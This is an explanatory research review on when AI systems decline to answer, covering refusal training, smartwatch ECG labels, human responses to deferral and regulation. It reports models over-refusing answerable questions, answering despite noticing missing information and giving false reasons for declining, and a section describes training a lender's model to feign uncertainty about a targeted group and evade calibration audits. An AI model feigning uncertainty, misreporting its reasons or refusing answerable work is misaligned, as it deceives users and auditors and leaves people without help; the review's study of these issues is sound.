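The model could probably answer if it had a picture of the inside of the closed box, so by the better-input test its input is incomplete. This looks like a limitation of the robot because the robot can't open the box. A robot with a working arm would help, but a stronger model would not.

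Telling models they could decline made them decline much more, but not more accurately. With one such prompt, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 75.9% of the questions it should have declined, up from 28.6%. The published figures imply that it also declined about 58% of the answerable questions, up from about 9%. Its overall accuracy at deciding when to decline stayed close to 60%.

Training the same model on labelled examples raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 26.9% to 83.3%. But Wu and colleagues found that the score was still 83.3% when they replaced the videos with random ones. A version trained without any video scored 86.1%, and a simple program that used only the words in the question scored 85.1%.

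The model had evidently learned which wordings tend to go with unanswerable questions. Wording doesn't help with a question about a white cabinet, because the same question is clear if the room has only one. A test of abstention therefore needs to pair the same question with both adequate and inadequate inputs. Otherwise, a model can score well without checking its input.

### Why do models notice a problem and answer anyway?

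A model that answers an unanswerable question may not have noticed the problem, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, distinguished these failures by examining the reasoning that models write before their final answer. They used a second language model to check whether each model had recognised in its reasoning that information was missing, and people checked a sample of the second model's judgments.

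DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recognised the problem in 45.3% of the questions with missing information but declined to answer only 18.6%. It noticed the problem but answered anyway in 26.7%, and showed no sign of noticing in the remaining 54.7%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking noticed the problem in 52.9% of cases and declined to answer in 21.1%.

Gu and colleagues then trained both models to classify a question as answerable or unanswerable before trying to solve it. If a model classified the question as unanswerable, it had to output that verdict and stop. Training began with 1,091 worked examples in this format and continued with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and receives points for good ones. The model received a point for declining a question with missing information and lost a point for declining a complete one.

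| | DeepSeek before | DeepSeek after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed missing information | 45.3% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 72.9% |
| Declined when information was missing | 18.6% | 88.5% | 21.1% | 72.4% |
| Declined complete questions | 0% | 7.6% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Answered complete questions correctly | 91.8% | 86.8% | 97.5% | 93.4% |

After training, both models declined almost every time they noticed a problem. Nearly all the remaining failures were questions where they didn't notice.

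The training also reduced the share of complete questions answered correctly by four or five percentage points. If losing a correct answer is as bad as giving an unsupported one, the training is worthwhile when more than about 7% of the questions people ask lack necessary information. In medicine, where an unsupported answer may be much worse than no answer, this threshold would be lower.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found further signs that models detect flaws they don't report. They gave five models mathematics problems with flaws such as a deleted number or an undefined operation. Some models invented the missing detail. Others repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit, often after recognising that the problem had no answer.

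The researchers interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept repeating its reasoning, it correctly declined to answer at one of these interruptions. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier could usually tell flawed problems from sound ones with more than 80% accuracy.

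The models could also often explain the flaw when interrupted. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers told them the question was unanswerable when asking them to explain why.

### Do models admit that a task is too hard?

Models seem to decline even less when the input is complete but the task is too hard for them. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines several numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The puzzle needs almost no outside knowledge, and including more numbers makes it harder.

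Without special instructions, the models almost never gave up, although the smallest, Qwen3-8B, failed on more than 65% of the hardest puzzles. Most failures looked like proper solutions but contained a small error, such as using a number twice. In one, DeepSeek-R1 had to reach 0.3 but gave an expression that equals 0.6.

Inviting the models to say when they could not solve a puzzle helped only a little. The researchers had one model, Qwen3-32B, attempt each puzzle several times, and counted a puzzle as within its ability if it succeeded more than half the time. With the invitation, 20% of its responses were attempts at puzzles beyond its ability, while only 3.4% were refusals of puzzles it could usually solve. On the hardest level, it declined only about 30% of the puzzles it should have.

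Guan and colleagues trained two models with a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above 50%, as in Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.5 for declining. Models rarely decline without prompting, so they had few chances to learn that declining can score better. The researchers therefore replaced the wrong answers in failed attempts with admissions of failure and added the edited attempts to the training. After training, the share of failures that were wrong answers rather than refusals fell from 65.5% to 7.0% for the smaller model and from 78.6% to 1.0% for the larger one.

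The training taught the model only one kind of refusal, though. For the puzzle with the target of 0.3, the researchers suggest that the model should have said "I cannot reach 0.3 with the given numbers". A reader could take this to mean either that the puzzle has no solution or that the model failed to find one.

### Is the stated reason right?

Liu and colleagues asked their models to explain why they had declined and checked the explanations against reference answers. Qwen3-14B declined 54.2% of the flawed mathematics problems and scored 48.2% for its reasons. If both figures are shares of all the flawed problems, as they appear to be, it gave the right reason for about 89% of the problems it declined. On the same assumption, the figures for the other four models were between 85% and 92%.

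That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models can tell a flawed question from a hard one. Every problem in this part of the test was flawed, and the models had instructions to decline if a problem lacked information or could not be solved, so blaming the question was always right. The test measured whether a model could say what was wrong with it.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, ran an experiment in which blaming the question was always wrong. They gave three models logic problems with a set of facts and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. Every conclusion was definitely one or the other. The experiment then had four steps:

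1. The models answered with only "True" and "False" to choose from.
2. The researchers added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it for 34.5% of the problems on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.
3. The researchers took the problems that the models had called "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models got about 66% right.
4. In a separate question, the researchers asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because they were incapable of answering or because the problem was objectively unanswerable. The models blamed the problem in 94.6% to 100% of cases.

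The researchers call the effect "Abstention Inflation" and conclude that models decline questions they can answer. The 66% figure supports this only in part, because guessing would give 50%. A model that could solve only about 32% of the problems and guessed on the rest would also get 66% right. Declining may also be sensible when wrong answers have serious consequences. A clinic that required 85% confidence, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule, would want a model to decline problems on which it was right 66% of the time.

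The stated reason for not answering is harder to defend, because the responses almost always cited missing information even though every problem had an answer. The limitation was in the models, so a user who believed the explanation would look for more facts when a stronger model might have solved the problem as it stood.

One explanation is that the models made errors in logic. In these datasets, "Unknown" is the correct label for a conclusion that the facts neither prove nor disprove. A model that chose this label may have wrongly assessed the facts as insufficient, then accurately reported that assessment when asked for a reason.

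Other results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One model's response described the word as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers also used a separate program to judge which conclusion the models' written reasoning supported. In 40.6% of the cases where a model chose "Unknown", the program judged that its reasoning supported the correct answer, but this figure is approximate because the program makes many mistakes.

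The models chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer, so the choice was not arbitrary. But the researchers report the models' reasons only for problems that had answers. Testing whether those reasons carry any information would also require asking about unanswerable problems and comparing the two sets, since a model that always blamed the question would be right about every unanswerable one.

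Ling and colleagues suggest that the cause is how developers train models to follow instructions. Some training examples show a model declining because a question has no answer, and others because the question is too hard. If both end in the same words and earn the same reward, the training does not reward the model for telling them apart. In a test of four sizes of the Gemma model, the tendency to overuse "Unknown" largely disappeared in the bigger ones. The researchers did not report whether the bigger models also gave better reasons.

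### Can training separate the two reasons?

If models confuse the reasons because training treats them alike, rewarding each reason separately might help. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* with UnsolvableRL, a method that gives a model two ways to decline. The model should answer "unsolvable" if the problem has no solution, and "beyond my capabilities" if it is still confused after long reasoning and will probably get the answer wrong.

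The researchers first built a collection of solvable and unsolvable problems, most of them puzzles that a computer can check. To make an unsolvable maze, for example, a program takes a solvable one, blocks the route with a wall, and confirms that no other route exists. A language model makes ordinary mathematics problems unsolvable by adding a contradiction to each.

During training, the model makes 12 attempts at each problem. Each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the kinds of responses that earn higher rewards more likely. It earns separate rewards for solving problems, recognising unsolvable ones and admitting a lack of ability.

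| Model's response | Reward if the problem has a solution | Reward if it has none |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | 1 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | λ(τ − β) | λ(τ − β) |

In the last row, β is the share of the current attempts that are correct, τ is a target for that share, and λ sets the size of the reward. If the target is 0.6 and only 3 of the 12 attempts are correct, β is 0.25 and admitting a lack of ability brings a reward of 0.35λ. If 9 are correct, β is 0.75 and the same response brings a penalty of 0.15λ. The model is therefore rewarded for giving up only on problems that it usually gets wrong. The target rises during training because a fixed one would eventually penalize every admission as the model improved.

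The penalty of 0.5 stops the model from calling everything unsolvable. Let p be the probability that a problem has no solution, and ε the chance that the model would solve it if it has one. The expected reward is (1 − p)ε for trying to answer and p − 0.5(1 − p) for saying "unsolvable". Trying to answer is better when

**p < (ε + 0.5) ÷ (ε + 1.5)**

A weak model that solves 10% of the solvable problems does best to call a problem unsolvable when the chance that it is unsolvable exceeds 37.5%. Without the penalty for wrongly calling a problem unsolvable, that threshold would be only 9%, so the model would do best to call a problem unsolvable even if it very probably had a solution.

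Even with the penalty, "unsolvable" doesn't always mean "probably unsolvable". If the weak model estimates a 40% chance that a problem has no solution, it gets a higher expected reward by answering "unsolvable" than by trying to solve it. For a model that solves 70% of the solvable problems, that chance must be above about 55% before "unsolvable" is the better choice. So how literally a user can take the stated reason depends partly on the training rewards.

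Peng and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out the penalty, the unsolvable examples or both. The table shows the results for two sizes of the Qwen3 model after the same amount of training.

| Unsolvable examples | Penalty for false "unsolvable" | Qwen3-1.7B: unsolvable problems detected | Qwen3-4B: unsolvable problems detected | Qwen3-4B: solvable problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.8% | 62.6% | 57.7% |
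| No | Yes | 4.2% | 44.4% | 65.2% |
| Yes | No | 85.0% | 84.8% | 60.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 74.2% | 81.5% | 62.6% |

The second row shows what the researchers call "capability collapse". If every training problem has a solution, saying "unsolvable" can only lose points, so the model learns not to say it. The smaller model almost stopped detecting unsolvable problems. A developer who penalized needless refusals without including training problems that justify refusal could easily cause the same collapse by accident.

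With both parts and longer training, Qwen3-4B detected 87.5% of the unsolvable problems, up from 38.8% before training. It also solved 69.4% of the solvable ones, up from 43.4%. The skill carried over unevenly to puzzles not in the training set. Detection rose from 69.0% to 87.0% on one kind of logic puzzle, but only from 0% to 15.8% on a sliding-tile puzzle.

### Did the model use the two responses correctly?

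These detection rates don't show how often the model confused "unsolvable" with "beyond my capabilities", and the paper has no table of the model's responses by type of problem. It reports a rejection rate, which appears to count the "beyond my capabilities" responses, but only for solvable and unsolvable problems combined.

For some puzzles, the published figures still allow a partial check. One set had 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable problems about finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. On average, the trained Qwen3-4B correctly called 96.5% of the unsolvable problems "unsolvable" and rejected 19 of the 100 problems as beyond its capabilities. It missed fewer than two of the unsolvable problems, so at least 17 of the 19 it rejected must have been solvable, which means it used "beyond my capabilities" mostly as intended on this puzzle.

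The model never used that response on the mathematics problems or the mazes. It solved 69.6% of the solvable mathematics problems, so it must have given a wrong answer or said "unsolvable" for the rest. The paper doesn't report how often it did each. The model also failed to solve about a third of the hard mazes that had a solution.

The rewards may explain some of this. The model always loses half a point for calling a solvable problem "unsolvable", but the reward formula for "beyond my capabilities" does not include whether the problem has a solution. If the model usually fails to notice a contradiction, it can earn a positive reward by answering "beyond my capabilities". Answering "unsolvable" would usually earn more, but there is no specific penalty for giving the wrong reason.

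The unsolvable problems were also contradictory or impossible, not degraded. A maze with every route blocked contains all the information needed to prove that there is no way through, whereas a coffee stain over the middle of a maze may be hiding a route. UnsolvableRL trains models to recognise the first kind of problem, but the blurred photographs in eye clinics are more like the second. A model for clinics would need training examples with necessary information hidden or missing, along with clear but difficult ones that it usually gets wrong.

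### Does the answer depend on the language?

Most of this research uses English. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, translated a set of mathematics problems into French and Greek to see whether models recognise unsolvable problems equally well in each language. The set has 313 solvable problems and 1,102 altered versions in which essential information is missing or contradictory. Unlike UnsolvableRL's training problems, this set includes incomplete inputs.

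Like Liu and colleagues, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether a problem was solvable. They then measured how often its prediction agreed with what the model wrote, and called this rate "faithfulness". The two disagree if, for example, the classifier predicts "unsolvable" and the model solves the problem anyway.

Models generally solved the most problems in English, and their activations also distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems best in English. But the Gemma and Qwen models, which had trained on many languages, had slightly lower agreement in English than in Greek (61.2% versus 62.6% for Gemma-4-31B). Llama-3.1-8B, which had little training in Greek, had higher agreement in English (54.4%) than in Greek (49.8%).

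The wording of the instructions mattered much more than the language. The table shows agreement on unsolvable problems, first when the instructions only asked for a solution and then when they also allowed the model to say there was none.

| Model | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 27.1% → 76.2% | 25.3% → 79.1% | 28.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.9% → 79.6% | 52.4% → 81.9% | 50.6% → 82.9% |
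| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.0% → 51.0% | 37.4% → 51.4% | 30.5% → 52.3% |

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues see this as evidence that permission to call a problem unsolvable helps models express what they have detected, especially in languages other than English. Some of the improvement may arise simply because the models answer "unsolvable" more often. An accurate classifier will usually predict "unsolvable" for unsolvable problems, so any instruction that leads to a model giving that answer more often will raise its agreement with the classifier. With the second set of instructions, the Gemma and Qwen models also wrongly declined more of the solvable problems in French and Greek than in English.

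The classifier's results may also overstate the models' abilities. Because the researchers trained it on the correct labels, it shows that the activations contain information about solvability, but not that a model uses that information when it writes its answer. The classifier also distinguishes only solvable problems from unsolvable ones, so it can't show whether a model has recognised that a solvable problem is too hard for it.

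## Should an AI system say which reason applies?

A clinic would like to know why the software declined to answer so it can decide whether to retake a photograph or call a specialist. Fan gives the example of a surgeon who wants to know whether a system's uncertainty comes from too few similar patients in the training data, artifacts in the image, or variation within the model itself. A confidence score doesn't distinguish between these sources.

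The reason also shows who can fix the problem. If the software rejects most photographs for blur, the clinic can train its operators or buy a better camera. If it mostly declines sharp photographs of lesions that it can't classify, only the developer can reduce the refusals. An auditor can also check a recorded reason, for example by looking at a photograph rejected as blurred to see whether it is.

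These benefits depend on the reason being right often enough, and on people responding to it sensibly.

### When is it worth retaking first?

Suppose retaking a photograph costs 1 and a referral costs 10, in a unit that combines money and time. A retake resolves 80% of the cases where the input was bad and none where the task was hard. Any case that the retake doesn't resolve goes to a specialist.

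Let q be the probability that the input was bad. Referring the patient immediately costs 10. Retaking first costs 1, plus 10 whenever the retake fails, so the average cost is

**1 + 10(1 − 0.8q) = 11 − 8q**

This is less than 10 when q is greater than 12.5%. The retake takes so little effort that it is worth trying even when the task is probably the problem.

The reason therefore matters only when it moves a case across the 12.5% threshold. The table shows the average cost per declined case if the clinic always takes the cheaper option.

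| Bad inputs among declined cases | No reason given | Reason always right | Reason right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.00 | 9.65 | 9.91 |
| 12.5% | 10.00 | 9.13 | 9.48 |
| 20% | 9.40 | 8.60 | 9.04 |
| 60% | 6.20 | 5.80 | 6.20 |

A reason saves the most when the clinic would otherwise be undecided. In the bottom row, a reason that is right 80% of the time saves nothing. When the software labels a case as hard, the chance of a bad input falls from 60% to 27%, but that is well above the line, so the clinic should still retake the photograph. If staff followed the label and referred the patient, the average cost would rise to 6.72, which is higher than with no reason. With this mix of cases, the label would have to be right about 91% of the time to be worth following.

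"Bad input" can also be too broad a reason. If a retake would resolve only 10% of bad inputs, retaking does not save money at these prices, even when the input is certainly bad. In the original IDx-DR trial, once repeated attempts had stopped working, telling the operator that the pupil was too small would have been more useful than saying that the image was poor.

A retake also gives evidence about the cause. If 60% of declined cases have bad inputs, a failed retake lowers the chance that the input is the problem to 23%. A second failure lowers it to about 6%, at which point the clinic should refer the patient. This assumes that every retake has the same chance of working, which is optimistic. Pepplinkhuizen, Hoeksema and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and clinical relevance of the single-lead Apple Watch electrocardiogram*, used a similar rule with heart patients. If the watch could not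 classify a recording, they tried again, up to three recordings in all.

The calculation leaves out any harm from delay. This hardly matters if the patient is still at the camera, but it could matter a great deal if the retake requires another appointment next month.

### Poor and inconclusive recordings on smartwatches

Some smartwatches already give separate labels for the two problems. They record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical signals, and software checks it for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm.

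The first version of Apple's ECG app had one label for almost everything it couldn't classify. According to Apple's *ECG App Instructions for Use*, an "inconclusive" result could mean electrical noise, a loose strap, a heart rate between 100 and 120, or a rhythm disorder the app was not designed to recognise. A user might need to tighten the strap or see a cardiologist, and the label didn't show which. In a trial with about 600 people, 12.2% of recordings were inconclusive. The app detected 98.3% of atrial fibrillation in the recordings it could classify, but only 85.2% when the inconclusive ones were included.

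The second version of Apple's ECG app added a "Poor Recording" label. Apple advises people who get it to rest their arms, dry their wrist, check the strap and move away from plugged-in electrical devices. "Inconclusive" now mostly covers pacemakers and other heart conditions, but it also covers a small number of people whose bodies don't produce a strong enough signal, for example because of where the heart sits in the chest. Their recordings are inadequate inputs, yet sitting still won't improve them. Apple's two labels are therefore closer to "try again" and "trying again may not help" than to "bad input" and "hard task", which is probably more useful to the person wearing the watch.

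Abu-Alrub, Strik and colleagues (2022), in *Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation*, tested three watches on 200 patients, half of whom had atrial fibrillation. Each patient made one recording with each watch. Heart-rhythm specialists then read the same recordings without seeing the software's results.

| Of 200 recordings | Apple | Samsung | Withings |
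|---|---|---|---|
| Software gave no diagnosis | 19 | 20 | 37 |
| – because of a poor recording | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| – because the heart rate was out of range | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| – because the result was inconclusive | 10 | 17 | 32 |
| Specialists could not interpret the recording | about 8 | about 30 | about 4 |

Only 7 of the 76 recordings without a diagnosis had the "poor recording" label. The specialists could interpret nearly all the Withings recordings, including at least about 33 of the 37 that the software couldn't classify. By the better-reader test, most of these were failures of the software, and the sensible next step was to send the recordings to a doctor.

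The Samsung results show the opposite pattern. The software classified 2 recordings as poor, while the specialists found about 30 uninterpretable, yet the software diagnosed atrial fibrillation more accurately. Abu-Alrub and colleagues suggest that this is because the software relies mainly on how regular the heartbeats are, while specialists also look for the activity of the heart's upper chambers, which requires a cleaner trace. A noisy recording can therefore be good enough for one method but not the other, so the label "poor recording" applies only to the method that assigned it.

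The heart-rate labels reflect limits each manufacturer chose. According to *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, a meta-analysis, Apple's software stops classifying above 150 beats per minute, Samsung's above 120 and Withings's above 100. At 130 beats per minute, a user could get a diagnosis from an Apple Watch but not from the other two, however good the recordings were. In the meta-analysis, the overall rate of inconclusive results was 15%, with 20% for Apple, 16% for the Withings Scanwatch and 14% for other brands. These figures combine all causes, so they don't show how many results a tighter strap would have made conclusive.

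Retaking an ECG takes about half a minute, so a retake is worthwhile even when the chance of a bad input is far below 12.5%. If a retake takes one minute, a doctor's visit takes an hour, and retakes again resolve 80% of bad inputs, the threshold is about 2%. A second recording is therefore worthwhile for almost everyone, whatever the label. The label is more useful for deciding what to change before the second recording, and whether to make a third.

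### How do people respond when a system declines?

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people to look for animals in pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 pictures that a model had been too uncertain to classify. Some pictures came with no message, and others came with a statement that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both.

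People were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only that the AI had deferred, compared with 58.4% when they saw no message. Seeing the prediction made them less accurate on average (57.8% against 60.2%). Their accuracy fell to 41.9%, worse than guessing, when they saw a wrong prediction without a warning that the AI had deferred. These results count against a suggestion by Kompa and colleagues that a medical system could abstain and still display its output, at least where the pictures that are hard for the model are also hard for people, as they were here.

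Bondi and colleagues think people may have concentrated harder once they knew the picture was difficult. Concentrating harder would help them spot a camouflaged antelope, but not an animal that the camera didn't capture. If the message gave the reason, people might know when the effort was worthwhile.

The same kind of message had a worse effect on clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination. An AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For one group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with "the model defers to you".

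| For the conditions with withheld or wrong predictions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the bad predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed treatments as often as when they saw wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took "defers to you" to mean that the condition was absent, although everyone in that group had ticked a box confirming that it didn't. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

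Giving a specific reason might prevent the misreading, since "the X-ray is too blurred to assess for pneumonia" would be hard to read as "no pneumonia". The experiment didn't include such a message because the researchers wanted to study withholding separately from the reasons for it.

The effect of a bare refusal may also depend on who receives it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people a series of financial decisions. One group got advice every time. The other group read that the AI would give advice when it judged this beneficial, and twice saw only "No advice available". Among people who rated themselves as financially skilled, the second group was more willing than the first to accept later advice (53% against 38%). Among everyone else, the second group was slightly less willing (68% against 73%), though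 that difference could be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to relief from having to weigh advice repeatedly. Annoyance may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. The group that always got advice received two recommendations of an alternative good option in place of the two refusals, and confident people who had already chosen well may have disliked this. The researchers also withheld advice at random, so the stated policy was not the real reason for withholding it, and participants got no feedback on whether their decisions were right.

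The most direct evidence about reasons comes from *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 136 American prescribing clinicians on what an AI system should show when it hands over a case. If the evidence supported several treatments equally, 71% wanted a list of the options and 15% wanted no recommendation. If the AI had seen too few similar patients, only 37% wanted the options and 47% wanted no recommendation.

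The clinicians evidently want what the screen shows to depend on why the system declined to answer. But most of them worked in one hospital system, they stated a preference rather than making decisions, and neither scenario involved a bad input, such as a missing blood test.

None of these experiments compared a message that gives a reason with one that doesn't. The pilot study of skin photographs gave patients reasons but had no comparison group. A direct test would show staff the same declined cases with no reason, the correct reason or a wrong one, and count how often they chose the right remedy. Research on producing explanations is also sparse. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) cites only one earlier paper that combines explainable AI with models that learn to reject.

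### What could go wrong?

The reason a system gives may be wrong. For example, language models have attributed their refusals to a problem with the question even though it had an answer. This is a good argument against asking a model to explain its refusal afterwards, but a weaker one against reporting the check that caused the refusal.

Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, show how a system can keep its reasons apart. Their program checks each prediction both for confidence and for signs of discrimination. For example, it might find that a classifier predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree and 40% of other people with the same degree. It then compares the individual with similar people from favoured and other groups. If a confident prediction looks unfair, a human reviewer receives the case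 with the rule and the comparison attached. If a fair-looking prediction has low confidence, the reviewer receives it as uncertain. The reviewer may still disagree with the fairness check but can at least see what it found. (When a prediction is both unfair and uncertain, the program reverses it without asking anyone, which is harder to defend.)

Giving a reason can also shift blame onto users and patients. Someone whose heart gives a weak signal could follow Apple's advice and still feel responsible for the failed recordings. A clinic with old equipment might get the blame for rejections that a more tolerant program would have avoided. Messages can reduce this problem by describing the recording instead of the person, and by suggesting another kind of test after a set number of attempts.

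Legal blame is a bigger worry. LaRocco and colleagues argue that responsibility belongs more naturally with the clinician when a case is truly ambiguous, and with the developer when the model has reached the limits of its knowledge. If courts adopted that rule, developers would have a financial incentive to make their software report ambiguous cases or bad photographs rather than gaps in its own knowledge. One clinician in the survey wrote that they would never want to use AI if "the clinician is held responsible at all". A reason from the developer's own software should not decide who pays unless someone independent has tested how often those reasons are right.

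Many cases have more than one cause. A photograph can be slightly blurred and also show a borderline lesion, and either a sharper picture or a more skilled reader might be enough for an answer. Forcing such cases into one category makes little sense. The software can report image quality and difficulty separately, or it can recommend the easiest remedy that has a reasonable chance of working, without naming a cause.

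Extra messages take time to read. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which clinicians accepted fewer recommendations as the number of alerts grew. They also cite a study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI results because weighing them took too much effort. A reason for declining is less of a burden because it appears only when someone has to act anyway. One line with the next step should be enough for the person at the camera, and the supporting measurements can go into a log.

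Detailed messages may help an attacker. Someone sending an insurer an altered photograph could use a message such as "sharpness 0.41, minimum 0.45" to adjust the picture until it passed. In an eye clinic, the person at the camera usually wants a correct result, so there is less need to withhold details, although some Thai nurses did edit rejected photographs to get a result. For insurance claims or identity checks, the system can name the fault and leave out the score and the cutoff. It should also limit the number of attempts, because an attacker can learn from every acceptance and rejection even without a message.

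### When the operator feigns uncertainty

A system's operator can be dishonest too. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to be unsure about these applicants and sends them to a slow review, where it keeps asking for more documents. Many applicants give up, and the lender's records show few refusals.

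The researchers built a training method, Mirage, that does this. For most people, the model learns in the usual way. For the targeted group, it learns to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, with the right one slightly ahead. If there are C possible answers, the target probability for the right one is

**ε + (1 − ε) ÷ C**

where ε sets the size of the lead. With two answers, "will repay" and "won't repay", and ε = 0.2, the right answer gets 60% and the wrong one 40%. A system that requires 85% confidence would then decline nearly everyone in the group. The lender could still use the model's real best guess privately.

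In a test on loan data, the researchers targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of all cases. The model's overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, and it was right for 94% of the targeted group, so an audit of accuracy alone would have found nothing wrong.

However, the model is now right much more often than its confidence implies. Suppose it reports 60% confidence for each of 100 people in an audit. If that figure were accurate, the model would be right for about 60 of them. But suppose 40 are targeted applicants, for whom it is right 95% of the time. It will then be right for about 38 of those 40 and 36 of the other 60, or 74 in all. The audit is meant to detect that gap of 14 percentage points.

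It works in four steps:

1. The lender commits to one version of its model, using cryptography that prevents it from substituting another version later.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases whose correct answers are known.
3. The lender runs the model on these cases and produces a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the auditor that the results came from the committed model without revealing how the model works.
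4. The protocol groups the predictions by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were right. The model fails if any gap exceeds a limit set in advance.

The gap at the targeted confidence level was about 11 percentage points in the loan test and 58 points in a test where the model gave artificially low confidence for pictures of willow trees. The proof took 0.42 seconds for each loan case but an estimated 333 seconds for each photograph of a face, so checking 1,000 faces would take almost four days.

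The audit can miss the deception if the reference cases include few people from the targeted group. A model can also be badly calibrated by accident, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as grounds for investigation rather than proof of dishonesty.

A dishonest lender could get around this audit by tampering with the quality gate instead of the model. It could reject the targeted group's documents as illegible before they reached the model, and the model's confidence scores would look normal. Disclosing the reason gives some protection, because an applicant who is told that a payslip was illegible can show it to someone else. An auditor can also compare how often the system gives each reason to different groups. A difference isn't proof of bad intent, since eye-screening software designed without that intent also rejects older people's photographs more often.

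### What does the law require?

Current rules deal mostly with what a manufacturer discloses before anyone uses the product. The FDA's rule for retinal diagnostic software, for example, requires labelling that explains how to obtain good images and warns about factors that affect their quality. According to LaRocco and colleagues, the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices relies on overall accuracy, results for subgroups and "model cards" (standard summaries of a model). They argue that American guidelines don't require a system to indicate whether its uncertainty in a particular case comes from the model or from the case.

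Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act similarly calls for instructions that describe a high-risk system's limitations and, where appropriate, the input data it needs. The Act also requires human oversight, but Lenders and colleagues point out that it gives little detail on how this should work. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but it is unclear whether this would help a loan applicant whose case the model declined to assess.

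Regulators can require reasons for individual cases, as the FDA's mammography rules do for incomplete examinations. A similar rule could require software to record inputs that failed a quality check separately from those that passed but got no answer.

### Four ways to report a refusal

A developer has roughly four options, shown here for a retinal photograph.

| Policy | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
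|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | "No result." | It can't give a false reason | Staff have to guess the remedy |
| Fixed code | "Poor image quality." | Clinics can count and compare rejections | It hides mixed causes and doubt |
| Graded estimate | "Image probably at fault (70%)", or "Cause unclear." | Each clinic can weigh it against its own costs | The percentages need testing against real retakes |
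| Checks and remedy | "Left eye out of focus. Brightness and field of view passed. Refocus and retake once. If that fails, refer." | Staff can verify it and act on it | It covers only the faults that the software can measure |

An AI system can reasonably omit the reason if the clinic would do the same thing in every case. When most declined photographs are bad and retakes are easy, a rule of "retake once, then refer" works well without identifying why the system declined.

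A fixed code is good for statistics, such as showing a manager that one camera produces three times as many blurred pictures as another. For a single patient, though, the code is the same whether the software had strong evidence for it or almost none.

A graded estimate solves that problem and suits clinics with different costs. With the earlier figures, a 20% chance of a bad input is enough to justify a retake. If the patient has already gone home and a retake costs 4 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 50%, and a 20% chance justifies a referral instead. But ordinary uncertainty scores can't supply these percentages, so a developer would need records of which declined cases a retake resolved. "Cause unclear" also needs an accompanying instruction. At the original costs, that default should be a retake, because if a bad input is as likely as not, retaking first costs 7 on average and referring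 costs 10.

The message with checks and a remedy is probably best for the person operating the camera. It reports what the software measured without asserting the whole cause, and it still works when there are several causes. The code and the estimate can go into the log for managers and auditors. Fan notes that clinicians and patients need different explanations, so the patient might see only that the picture was unclear and that this doesn't show whether the eye is diseased.

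If a chatbot declines because information is missing, it should name the missing item: "You gave the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight." The user can check that immediately. If the chatbot can't name anything specific, it has no good reason to blame the question, and it would be more honest to say that it couldn't find a reliable answer but that an expert or a stronger model might.
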